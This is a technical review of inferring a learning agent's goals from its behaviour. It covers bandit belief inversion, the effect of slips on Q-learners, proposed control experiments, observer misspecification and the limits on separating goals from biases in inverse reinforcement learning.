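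Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only "relevant" rounds, in which the learner picks an arm other than its usual one and both arms have a probability of at least γ. A higher γ makes each estimate more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use. The share of rounds that qualify, which they call coverage, typically rises while the learner is comparing the arms and then falls towards zero as it settles. A learner that settles later therefore gives an observer more rounds from which to recover its beliefs.

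A learner that changes slowly also gives the observer more time to measure each policy. Petriconi and colleagues study learners that update only after every batch of n choices, so the observer can estimate the probabilities by counting choices within each batch. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, their formula gives a maximum error, at 95% confidence, of 9.4 percentage points in every estimated probability for batches of 500, and 4.3 points for batches of 2,000. But with the longer batches, the observer sees only 10 policies instead of 40.

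Their simulations with four arms, each repeated 100 times, support this. An observer who knew the exact probabilities recovered the learner's beliefs almost perfectly. When the observer had to estimate the probabilities from batches, larger batches gave smaller errors, and raising γ made the estimates more stable but reduced the coverage. The method also worked approximately on three learners that follow somewhat different rules, including Thompson sampling itself, which generally gave the smallest errors of the three. An observer who was wrong about the learner's initial uncertainty made the largest errors before the learner had much data.

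The main score used by Petriconi and colleagues multiplies the average error in the relevant rounds by the coverage, so it falls towards zero as the learner settles, even if the observer's estimates get no better. In a test with eight arms, the score was very low mainly because almost no rounds qualified. They say this low score is not a sign of better inversion.

### From beliefs back to rewards

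Believed gaps are useful to an observer who wants to predict or correct the learner's choices. If the observer wants to know what the learner would like after more experience, the beliefs are only part of what it needs. A listener whose only experience of opera is one bad recording may rate opera far below its true value to them. An observer who knows what the listener has heard can allow for this, as Giles and Chan's observer does.

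Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, show how a learner's averages can be misleading. They ran a Thompson sampler 10,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each, on two arms with the same true average. Across runs, the first arm's share of pulls was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so in some runs the learner tried one arm much less than the other. Confidence intervals calculated in the usual way from the learner's averages contained the true values less often than they should. The problem arises when arms tie for best. With a single best arm and a gap of 1, the number of pulls of the worse arm stayed close to its predicted value of 2 ln T / Δ², or about 18.

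Their remedy is to make the learner act as if it were less certain, by multiplying the variance of its beliefs by a factor that grows slowly with T. The learner then explores more, and the usual confidence intervals become valid for long runs. In a simulation with four arms, two of them tied for best, the intervals contained the true averages about as often as they should. Halder and colleagues call the increase in regret modest because regret grows by at most about the same factor, but in this simulation the factor was 9.7. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves a similar limit for this kind of learner, showing that the expected number of pulls of a poor arm grows at most roughly in proportion to the factor.

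An observer who sees only the choices should also benefit from the extra exploration. If the learner pulled a poor arm 9.7 times as often, the minimum error in Guo and colleagues' theorem would fall to about a third of its value. The learner's choice probabilities would also take longer to approach 0 or 1, giving the observer more rounds in which to recover the learner's beliefs.

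## Experiments that tell the explanations apart

A higher slip probability changes several things at once, and any of them might have made Giles and Chan's Q-learner more informative:

- **Time to settle.** The same action leads to different outcomes on different occasions, so the learner needs more experience to estimate its value.
- **Changes of policy.** Unexpected outcomes give the learner more reasons to revise its choices along the way.
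- **Cells visited.** Slips push the learner into parts of the grid it would otherwise have missed or avoided.
- **Trajectory length.** A longer trajectory contains more choices. In a corridor where a slip leaves the agent where it is, five steps forward take an average of 6.25 moves at ε = 0.2 and 12.5 at ε = 0.6. A slip into the hole, on the other hand, can end a trajectory early.
- **Differences between action values.** An agent slips east or west equally often whether it tries to go north or south. The gap in value between those two actions is therefore 1 − ε times the difference in value between the northern and southern cells. If the cells' own values stay the same, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the gap.

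A simulation can easily record all five. The obvious first step is to repeat the grid experiment, log these quantities, and see which change more for the Q-learner than for the other demonstrators. The lowest slip probability in the original experiment was 0.2, so a repeat should also include a grid with no slips.

The experiment should also include many more simulations. If the observer's log loss varies between simulations with a standard deviation of 1 bit, an experimenter would need about 1,600 simulations at each slip probability to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 bits at the 5% significance level. With 150 at each, the smallest difference they could detect that reliably would be about 0.3 bits.

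### What the grid results rule out

The original results already provide a rough test. Slips made the stationary demonstrator less informative, hardly affected the direct-evaluation learner and appeared to help the Q-learner.

Wider coverage and longer trajectories should help an observer infer the goals of any demonstrator, including a stationary one. Coverage also had limited room to improve because each trajectory started in a random cell. Even without slips, 100 trajectories would begin in each possible starting cell at least four times on average.

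Coverage and length may still matter despite the stationary demonstrator's loss, because the smaller differences between action values could have hidden their benefit. Suppose the northern cell is worth 1 unit more than the southern one, and the observer is comparing this with the hypothesis that the southern cell is worth 1 unit more. With β = 2, a choice between north and south supplies an average of 1.06 nats of evidence at ε = 0.2 and 0.30 at ε = 0.6. Even if the trajectory is twice as long at ε = 0.6, the total is about 43% lower than at ε = 0.2, so the extra length helps but doesn't make up for the smaller difference in action values.

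This may affect a learner less at first. The stationary demonstrator knows ε, so its action values are closer together from its first move. A learner's early estimates depend on the few outcomes it has had. In the two-button example, its first estimate is +1 or −1 whatever the slip probability. Coverage and length could therefore produce a net gain for a learner even though the stationary demonstrator has a net loss.

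The direct-evaluation learner is evidence against explanations in which reacting to outcomes, or changing policy while learning, is enough to turn slips into an advantage. It does both but showed no gain. Again, the smaller value differences may have cancelled a real benefit, leaving its information roughly constant.

In the two-button example, slips never make the learner's reactions more informative. If reactions explain the Q-learner's gain, something about the grid must make them more frequent or more informative as slips increase.

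### How slips could slow only the Q-learner

The two learners differ in how they pass value back from a reward to earlier moves. Suppose a corridor leads to a reward of 1, the only available action is to move forward, and there is no discounting. As before, a slip leaves the learner in the same cell.

A direct-evaluation learner gives every move full credit after its first trajectory, including the moves that slipped, because the reward did eventually follow them.

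A Q-learner instead uses its current estimate for the next cell. After a slip, the next cell is the one it was already in, so the target equals its existing estimate. It learns nothing from this update, but the update still counts as a visit, so later, better targets move the estimate less.

The table shows the estimates after ten trajectories. In the last column, the learner slips once in every cell on every trajectory, which is the average number of slips per cell at ε = 0.5.

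| Move | Direct evaluation, with or without slips | Q-learning, no slips | Q-learning, with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the reward | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Second to last | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Third to last | 1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

(These figures assume that the learner calculates all its targets from the estimates it held when the trajectory began.)

In this corridor, slips delay the Q-learner but don't affect the direct-evaluation learner. That would fit Giles and Chan's suspicion that slower convergence was partly responsible, and would explain why only one of their learners gained. On an open grid, though, slips usually move the learner to a different cell, which can spread value along other routes.

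The delay might not help the observer either, if it mostly prolongs the early stage, when the learner's choices are nearly random. With β = 2, a learner that estimates a move's value at 0.15 would choose it over an untried alternative only 58% of the time.

### Five controls

An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

**The experimenter can slow the learner without adding noise** by keeping ε fixed and starting each visit count at 1 instead of 0, so that the first result moves an estimate only halfway to its target. The observer's simulated learners do the same. If slower convergence is what helps, the observer should learn more. Guo and colleagues did something similar for bandits by making their learners explore more without changing the randomness of the rewards.

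The two-button example is poorly suited to this test. When the learner is slowed in this way, an observer gets less information from its first reaction (0.16 bits instead of 0.47), and its intermediate policies distinguish apple lovers from banana lovers less clearly than its final policy does when there are no slips. The test needs a task in which an observer can learn something from the intermediate policies that the final policy doesn't show, such as a listener's second-favourite genre.

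An experimenter could also slow the learner by letting it update only after a batch of choices, like the learners in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*. But the observer would then see more choices from each policy. The paper notes that its comparisons between batch sizes partly reflect the delay in learning.

An experimenter can raise ε and keep the learning curve the same by speeding up the learner, for instance by letting it go over each trajectory several times. If the gain from noise depends on slower convergence, it should disappear. It would be better to match the curves on how far each learner's policy is from its final policy after each trajectory than on average reward, because slips lower the reward that even the best policy can earn.

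In the **shuffled-trajectories experiment**, the observer receives the same trajectories in a random order, knows that the original order is missing, and averages over the possible orders. Ten trajectories have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the experimenter would have to sample some of them or shuffle only within short blocks, such as blocks of five, which have 120 orders each. Shuffling within blocks breaks most of the links between an outcome and the next choice but keeps the long-term trend, so it could also separate the agent's reactions to outcomes from its gradual improvement.

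In one experiment, the experimenter copies the learner after each update, switches off the copy's learning and runs it for one new trajectory. The observer sees this trajectory instead of the one the learner learns from. The observer still sees behaviour from every policy the learner passes through, but cannot connect a change in policy to the outcome that caused it.

**This experiment equalises the number of choices used for inference.** The observer sees every trajectory in full, so that its simulated learners have the right history, but it updates its beliefs about θ using only a fixed number of randomly selected choices from each. If slips help by making trajectories longer, the gain should disappear.

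The table shows whether the observer's gain should appear under each control if a single explanation accounts for all of it. The first column of results shows whether slowing the learner should produce a gain without extra slips.

| Explanation | Slower learner, same slips | More slips, same learning curve | Shuffled trajectories | Fresh samples | Equal number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
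| **Graded choices:** slips bring the agent closer to the most informative error rate | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Reactions:** slips cause outcomes that the learner then responds to | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| **Successive improvements:** slips make the learner's steps larger or easier to measure | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Slower convergence:** slips keep the learner's policy changing for longer | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
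| **Wider coverage:** slips take the learner to more cells | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Longer trajectories:** slips give the observer more choices | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These controls cannot distinguish graded choices from wider coverage. The experimenter could separate the two by raising β along with ε so that the agent's error rates stay about the same. A gain from graded choices should then disappear, while a gain from coverage should remain. This would also test whether smaller value differences were hiding a benefit for the stationary demonstrator. In the north and south example, doubling β at ε = 0.6 restores the evidence from each choice to 1.06 nats, so a trajectory twice as long would supply twice as much evidence as at ε = 0.2.

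More than one explanation may be right, in which case a control would reduce the gain from slips without removing it. The experimenter should therefore run each control at several slip probabilities. If a control lowers the information by the same amount at every probability, it has removed something useful to the observer, but not the reason that slips help.

### Shuffling the two-button example

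Giles and Chan did not try shuffling, but their two-button example is small enough to work out by hand. As before, the fruits are worth +1 and −1, and β = 2. The learner chooses its first button at random, then presses it again with probability 88% if it gave the +1 fruit and 12% if it gave the −1 fruit.

The observer now has two records, each showing a button and the fruit it delivered, but doesn't know which came first. For each value of θ, it adds the probabilities of the two possible orders. The chance that each button delivered the recorded fruit is the same in both orders and for both values of θ, so it cancels when the observer compares the two values.

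1. **If the two fruits are the same,** the order doesn't matter. Suppose both are apples from the same button. The learner must have repeated its choice after an apple, which has a probability of 88% for an apple lover and 12% for a banana lover. The observer therefore gives "apple lover" a probability of 88%. If the apples came from different buttons, the learner must have switched, and the probability is 12%.
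2. **If the fruits are different,** the two orders cancel out. Suppose button A delivered an apple once and a banana once. An apple lover would repeat its choice with probability 88% if the apple came first and 12% if the banana did. A banana lover has the same two probabilities the other way round. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the records are no evidence about θ. The same happens if the fruits came from different buttons.
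3. **The fruits are the same half the time, whatever ε is.** Averaged over apple lovers and banana lovers, the learner is equally likely to repeat its choice or switch. The second press is therefore equally likely to be A or B after any first result, and the second fruit is equally likely to be an apple or a banana.

The information from the shuffled records is therefore

½ × [1 − h(σ(β))] = ½ × 0.47 = 0.24 bits

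at every slip probability. Half of the learner's information depends on the order of its two trajectories. A stationary agent would lose nothing, so shuffling raises the slip probability at which the learner overtakes it from about 0.32 to about 0.39.

The observer needs to know that the records are shuffled. If it treated a random order as the real one, it would always give one kind of fruit lover a probability of 88% but be right only 69% of the time. Its average log loss would be 1.08 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit it started with. An experimenter who shuffled the trajectories without changing the observer's model would therefore overstate how much order matters.

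Fresh sampling has a different effect. The observer sees a press from the policy that the learner adopted after its first fruit, but doesn't see that fruit or the button it came from. An apple lover's new policy favours A if it got an apple from A or a banana from B, and the total probability of these two cases is 1 − ε. The apple lover's copy therefore presses A with probability

(1 − ε)σ(β) + ε(1 − σ(β))

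| Slip probability ε | Original order (bits) | Shuffled (bits) | Fresh press from the new policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0 |

Seeing more presses from the same frozen policy would help, but the observer could learn no more than 1 − h(ε) bits in total, even if it knew the policy exactly. That limit is 0.28 bits at ε = 0.2 and 0.12 bits at ε = 0.3.

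Without slips, a fresh press is as useful as the original, because the learner's new policy always favours the button that delivers its favourite fruit. At ε = 0.5, the new policy depends equally on the unseen fruit and the learner's tastes, so a fresh press carries no information about those tastes. If the Q-learner's gain on the grid came mainly from reactions, fresh sampling should therefore harm inference most where slips are most common.

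### When the order doesn't matter

Slow learning can help even an observer who doesn't know the order of the learner's choices. With the successive-elimination learner that Guo and colleagues studied, the observer needs only the number of times the learner tried an option before dropping it, and shuffling the record doesn't change that number.

When slower convergence makes a learner's goals easier to infer, some of the evidence may be in how often the learner took each action before it settled, and some in what it did after each outcome. Shuffling would remove only the second kind of evidence, so the prediction in the table is that only part of the gain would disappear.

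Other observers should do worse when learning is slow. The observer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work pools all of a Boltzmann learner's choices, and the limit on that observer's total error has two parts. One comes from the finite number of choices, and the other from the difference between the learner's estimates and the true values. Slower learning directly increases only the second part.

For long runs, the first part of the limit is larger if the learner's total error grows as the square root of T, the number of rounds, and the second part is larger if that error grows as T^0.75. The paper contains no experiments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the limit is close to the error an observer would really make.

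An experimenter could test this by giving the same records to two observers, one that models the learning and one that pools the choices. If slower convergence supplies evidence through changes in policy, the first observer should improve as the learner slows down, while the second should get worse.

### Tests on people and animals

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published any of these controls for the slip result, in simulation or with human or animal learners, so the explanation that Giles and Chan suggested in 2020 remains untested.

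Some published simulations approximate individual controls. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, the observer sees batched learners choose repeatedly under each policy, but the learners then update on those choices, so the observer still sees the experience that changed the policy. Sivakumar and colleagues reconstruct a learner's successive policies, but from its original trajectories rather than fresh ones. Neither study compares different slip probabilities.

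Experiments on people have mostly tested what observers learn about a task, not what they infer about someone's goals. In *Vicarious Neural Processing of Outcomes during Observational Learning*, participants watched videos of an actor learning which joystick movement went with each coloured stimulus, and saw whether each movement was correct. The experimenters made the actor's progress similar to that of people who had learned the task themselves by trial and error, so that observers and learners saw similar numbers of successes and failures.

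A scripted actor would make it easy to match learning curves in a test of slips. But the actor in this study was unusually consistent, never repeating a mistake while searching for the right movement and making no mistakes after finding it. The participants also knew that the actor was trying to give correct answers, so they had no preferences to infer.

*Observing errors in a combination of error and correct models favors observational motor learning* reports that people learned a movement better after watching a mixture of errors and correct actions than after watching correct actions alone. Watching only errors had no effect. This fits the idea that observers can benefit from imperfect behaviour, but the experiment measured the observers' own motor skill immediately afterwards, not whether they understood the other person's goals any better. Its authors say the reason for the benefit is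 unknown.

To test the explanations with human demonstrators, an experimenter needs to know their true rewards. One solution is to pay participants different amounts for the two fruits and let them discover which pays more. The experimenter can then check the observer's answer, and most of the controls have a practical equivalent:

- **Slow the learner:** show participants the payment for only some of their choices, and tell the observer which ones they saw.
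- **Match the learning curve:** give participants extra practice when slips are common, and include the practice in the observer's record.
- **Shuffle:** reorder the recorded choices and outcomes, which requires no new participants and would work equally well with recordings of animals.
- **Freeze the policy:** hide the outcomes for a few choices, so that participants have nothing new to learn from.
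- **Equalise the choices:** use the same number of choices from each participant to update the observer's beliefs.

Freezing would be the least exact of these controls, since people may remember their last few choices and repeat or avoid them even without seeing the results. The experimenter would also have to assume a rule for how the participants learn. In a simulation the observer can have the correct rule, but with people a fall in information under one of these controls might come from assuming the wrong rule instead.

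## What the observer must know about the demonstrator

In Giles and Chan's main simulations, the observer knew exactly how the demonstrator chose its actions and how it learned. An observer of real people would have to guess, so Giles and Chan also tested observers with the wrong model of the demonstrator. Most of the benefit of watching a learner disappeared when the observer did not realise that the demonstrator was learning.

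### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Giles and Chan paired a Q-learner with an observer who assumed it was stationary, and a stationary demonstrator with an observer who assumed it was a Q-learner. They ran 150 simulations of each pairing on the grid, with β = 2. The observer considered 25 candidate reward functions and initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories, the average probability was barely higher in either pairing.

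An observer is unlikely to be undecided after seeing that many trajectories, so an average this low probably means that the observer was confident of a wrong answer in most simulations, although the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

The two-button example shows how this can happen. Suppose the fruits are worth +1 and −1, β = 2 and the slip probability is 0.2. A stationary apple lover presses A 92% of the time. A learner presses its first button at random, but an observer who takes it for a stationary demonstrator treats that press as strong evidence. The observer's log loss starts at 1 bit, and after two presses its average is:

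| Demonstrator | Observer assumes a learner | Observer assumes a stationary demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.53 bits | 1.45 bits |
| Stationary | 0.90 bits | 0.21 bits |

An observer that mistakes the learner for a stationary demonstrator is worse off than before it saw anything. Yet the average probability it gives to the true goal rises from 50% to 61%, because it is right more often than not. Giles and Chan report average probabilities, so their results may understate the harm from this mistake.

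Individually, the earliest trajectories on the grid misled the observer most. A learner that has settled behaves much as a stationary model predicts, so its later trajectories mislead the observer less, but the early errors remain in the cumulative total. Giles and Chan see this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Rehearsal protects an observer who assumes a stationary policy, but it also removes the period in which a learner can reveal preferences that its final policy hides.

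An observer could sometimes detect the mistake. In the button example, a stationary demonstrator repeats its first press 85% of the time, while a learner repeats it only 50% of the time. In a group of twenty, about 17 stationary demonstrators would repeat their first press, compared with about 10 learners.

### Getting the learning rule slightly wrong

Giles and Chan also tried a smaller error, in which the observer knew that the demonstrator learned by TD(λ) but assumed the wrong value of λ, which sets how directly the learner credits earlier actions with later rewards. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function an average probability of at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8. The observer did better than one that ignored learning, except when the assumed value was furthest from the true one, where it did about as badly.

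This is probably because every value of λ makes the learner repeat moves that eventually led to rewards, and λ mainly affects how soon it starts repeating them. In the music app, a direct-evaluation learner became more likely to reopen the archive after one good session there, while a Q-learner needed two. An observer who assumes the wrong λ therefore predicts the correct change in behaviour but expects it too early or too late.

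This tolerance has limits. An average probability of 20% on the true reward function still leaves 80% on wrong ones. The observer's other assumptions were also all correct, including β, the learning rate and the learner's starting estimates. A mistake about the kind of learning can do more harm, as when an observer assumes that a model-based learner is model-free and concludes that it dislikes apples when it likes them.

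Giles and Chan suspect, but did not test, that a wrong β would matter less with a learner than with a stationary demonstrator. They base this on their plots, where inference from the stationary demonstrator seemed more sensitive to β.

### Mistaking a bias for a preference

The observer can also be wrong about how the demonstrator plans. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an observer who knew each agent's bias with one who always assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10. Whether the observer knew the bias mattered much more than which bias the agent had. In some cases, the observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. In the driving simulation, too, a wrong model made inference much worse.

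Suppose a listener using the music app considers only the next reward. Jazz gives some enjoyment at once and opening the archive gives none, so this listener always plays jazz, even if they love folk. An observer who knows the listener is short-sighted keeps the probability of "folk lover" at 50%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 3 lowers it to about 1 in 210,000 after five sessions. If half of all such listeners are folk lovers, the second observer's average log loss after those sessions is 8.8 bits, compared with 1 bit before it saw anything.

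The observer could avoid most of this harm with an imperfect model. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. Even an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor, did better than one that ignored short-sightedness. But Chan, Critch and Dragan add that the observer would need a precise model to learn more from an irrational agent than from a rational one.

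Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead attributed the missed deadline to a strong preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

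Some of the agents in their simulations misjudge how often moves slip sideways. These misjudgements cause larger errors in the observer's inferences as slips become more common. Suppose a stationary apple lover with β = 2 wrongly believes that the buttons never slip, when in fact ε = 0.4. It values the buttons at +1 and −1 and presses A 98% of the time. An observer who assumes that the agent knows ε expects slips to shrink the gap in value between the buttons to a fifth of its full size. To explain such consistent presses, the observer must conclude that the fruits differ by 10 units, when they differ by 2. At ε = 0.2, the same mistake would give 3.3 units. A direct-evaluation learner can't make this mistake, because it averages what each button has delivered and holds no belief about ε.

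### When the observer knows only that regret is low

An observer may know that the demonstrator learns well without knowing its learning rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much the observer can infer when this is all it knows about the demonstrator. Their observer sees each action but not the rewards, and gives a new estimate of the rewards in every round. It succeeds if its total error over T rounds grows more slowly than T, so that the average error tends to zero.

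They measure the error in three ways:

- **Best-response distance** is the reward an agent would lose by taking whichever action the observer's estimate ranks highest.
- **KL distance** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Boltzmann policy for the estimated rewards and the one for the true rewards.
- **Largest error** is the biggest mistake in the estimated reward of any single action. (Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing the learner does, so the observer is told what the rewards add up to.)

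First suppose the observer knows only that the learner's total regret is at most f(T), where f(T)/T tends to zero. The observer can keep the best-response distance low with a crude estimate. In each round, it assigns an estimated reward of 1 to the action the learner took last and 0 to all the others. An agent acting on this estimate would copy the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's total regret would be at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers the first round, when there is nothing to copy. In a problem with several states, the observer uses the learner's last action in each state, and the extra 1 becomes the number of states.

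This estimate identifies good actions but does not show how good the others are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. For example, a learner that has two actions and takes the first in every round has no regret if the actions are worth 1 and 0, or if both are worth ½. The observer sees the same record in both cases and so must give the same estimate. The two reward functions differ by ½ for each action, so the estimate must be wrong by at least ¼ in one of the cases. This error recurs in every round, so the total grows in proportion to T. The two reward functions also lead to different Boltzmann policies, so the observer also fails on KL distance with the same learner.

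The proof shows that low regret does not guarantee that a learner will reveal its preferences. Because the proof needs only one unhelpful learner, it leaves open whether a typical no-regret learner hides them.

### Averaging a Boltzmann learner's choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a known, fixed β. Its estimates of the rewards approach the true values, so that its total error over T rounds is at most f(T). The observer does not need to know how the learner updates its estimates. It counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the rewards that would lead to those proportions. If p(a) is the share of rounds in which the learner took action a, then

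estimated reward of a = (1/β) × [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all actions] + constant

The constant makes the rewards add up to the known total.

In the earlier example, where an agent with β = 2 pressed its buttons at random 100 times before settling, this method gives an estimated difference of only 0.4 units after 100 settled presses, when the true difference is 1. The estimate rises to about 0.85 after 1,000 settled presses and about 0.98 after 10,000, because the early presses stay in the record but make up a shrinking share of it.

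The general proof has three steps:

1. The observed proportions approach the learner's average choice probabilities, because chance deviations tend to cancel out.
2. The average choice probabilities approach the settled ones. An error of a given size in the learner's estimates changes any choice probability by at most β/2 times that amount.
3. The observer converts probabilities into rewards by taking logarithms. This magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare actions, so the limit on the error is divided by κ, the smallest probability or observed proportion of any action.

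With K actions, the largest error in round t is then at most

(2/βκ) × √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

and this holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, once the learner has tried every action.

The result shows that the error eventually disappears if κ stays well above zero, but the limit is a poor estimate of the error's size. In the button example, with T and t both 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit's first term alone is 0.44 units, whereas sampling variation would typically produce an error of less than 0.01. The limit also leaves out the rounds before the learner has tried every action, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this period could be long if there are many actions.

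In a problem with several states, the same method recovers the relative values of the actions in each state, with error weighted more heavily in states the learner visits often. The observer still has to set the total value of the actions in each state, so it still cannot detect potential shaping.

Noise in the learner's choices makes averaging possible. With a fixed β, the learner never stops taking inferior actions, so its regret grows in proportion to T and it is not a no-regret learner. The observer can infer from these mistakes how much worse those actions are. A learner that gradually raised β could reduce its average regret to zero, but it would make these mistakes less and less often.

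| Measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner with known β |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Total at most 1 + f(T) | Would follow from a limit on KL distance |
| KL distance | No useful limit in general | Conjectured limit proportional to β√(KT) |
| Largest error | No useful limit in general | Limit proved, once the learner has tried every action |

The conjectured limit on KL distance applies to a single state. For several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a limit that also grows as √T but depends on the number of states. Averaging already gives some control over the first two measures. For example, if no estimated reward is wrong by more than e, acting on the estimates loses at most 2e per round. The conjectured limits would not depend on κ and would cover the early rounds.

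The paper states a limit on best-response distance proportional to the limit on KL distance, but its proof supports only a weaker one, proportional to √(T × the KL limit). For example, suppose two actions differ in value by a small amount g, and the observer narrowly ranks them in the wrong order. The KL distance is only about β²g²/8, but an agent acting on the observer's estimate loses g. If the conjecture is true, the total best-response distance would therefore grow no faster than T^0.75, which is still slower than T.

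Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold when rewards vary by chance.

### What knowing the algorithm adds

In the work of Guo and colleagues, observers who knew the learner's rule estimated how far each bandit option fell short of the best one. Their learners have low regret, but this doesn't contradict the impossibility result for no-regret learners, which concerns observers who don't know the rule.

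An observer who knows the learner's rule for choosing options can use the number of times it tried an inferior option to estimate the difference in reward between that option and the best one. Knowing only that the learner's regret is low is not enough to do this.

Noise in the rewards also affects what the observer can infer. If each option's reward never varied, a learner who knew this could try each option once and then stay with the best. The observer could then tell which option was best, but not how much worse the others were. When rewards vary, a careful learner has to test an option more times the closer it is to the best, so the number of tests is evidence of the size of the gap.

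### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a demonstrator's goals from its way of planning. An observer therefore cannot avoid all these assumptions by inferring the two together. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees the policy p(R) and wants to know R.

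For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because one can define a planner that produces the same policy whatever the rewards are. Someone who always presses the apple button may love apples and choose well, love bananas and always do the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and press the button out of habit.

More observations don't help, because these explanations can predict the same behaviour in every environment. Watching a learner doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting covers behaviour that depends on the past if each state includes the whole history. For example, if β and every reward change sign for Giles and Chan's learner, its estimates change sign too, because they start at zero and depend only on rewards and earlier estimates. The product of β and each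 estimate stays the same, so the learner makes every choice with the same probability as before. An observer therefore can't distinguish an apple lover who repeats successes from a banana lover who repeats failures.

Preferring simpler explanations would not reliably rule out the second one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short extra instruction can turn any explanation that fits into one with both the goals and the planner reversed. Another can extract the policy and attach it to a planner that ignores rewards. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest one that fits.

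They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than these. A full account of a person's planning would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

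Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for any policy a machine follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the machine loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about goals or rationality that it cannot learn from behaviour. They don't think the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

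### Assumptions that separate them

Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to leave room for unknown biases. Their first is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some goals are known.** The observer first learns how the person plans from tasks where it knows the rewards, then uses that planner to infer the rewards in other tasks.
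- **The person is close to optimal.** The observer starts with a model of an optimal planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

They used a neural network as the planner and tested both approaches on simulated people with biases. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this harmed the inferences more than learning the biases improved them. They conclude that, for now, observers should combine data with what researchers already know about human biases.

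In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that fitting goals and planner together without either extra assumption gave inferred rewards that were worth about nothing on average, just as random rewards would be. He also conceded that the first assumption has no precise definition, since one complicated planner could behave differently in every task. In practice, the researchers relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns.

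The assumption that some goals are known is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an experimenter can create goals by paying people. Filan suggested paying in lottery tickets. Under expected-utility theory, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, whereas doubling a sum of money may not double its value to the person. This still assumes that people want to win the lottery, but few would object to that.

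Shah also partly defended the Boltzmann formula, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. However, it handles systematic errors poorly. If a person makes the same mistake every time, an observer using it must either attribute the mistakes to a long run of bad luck or conclude that the person wanted the result.

A learner's policy changes, so the assumption of consistent planning would have to apply to its learning rule. An observer could infer that rule from tasks where it knows the rewards, but could use it to infer rewards in other tasks only if the learning rule is the same there.

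### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

An observer may also have recordings of several people with the same goal but different levels of skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method for this case called IRLEED. It assumes that demonstrator i chooses by a version of the Boltzmann formula, using the rewards

θ + εᵢ

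where θ is the shared true reward and εᵢ is that person's bias. (This εᵢ has nothing to do with slips.) Each person also has their own βᵢ, so the method distinguishes people who choose inconsistently from people who consistently pursue slightly wrong goals. It estimates θ and all the εᵢ and βᵢ together by making the recorded behaviour as probable as possible.

Beliaev and Pedarsani generated 40 trajectories on a grid from each of five imperfect policies and repeated this for 121 combinations of bias and inconsistency. Policies trained on the rewards that IRLEED inferred did 30% better on average than policies from a standard method, which treated all the trajectories as coming from one expert. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were consistent but biased. In a simulated moon-landing task with inconsistent and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best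 demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the method it extends.

The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains. A demonstrator's behaviour depends only on βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), so the observer can choose any θ and adjust the biases to fit. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many solutions and that they cannot guarantee recovering it. The more general version of their method adds a penalty for large biases.

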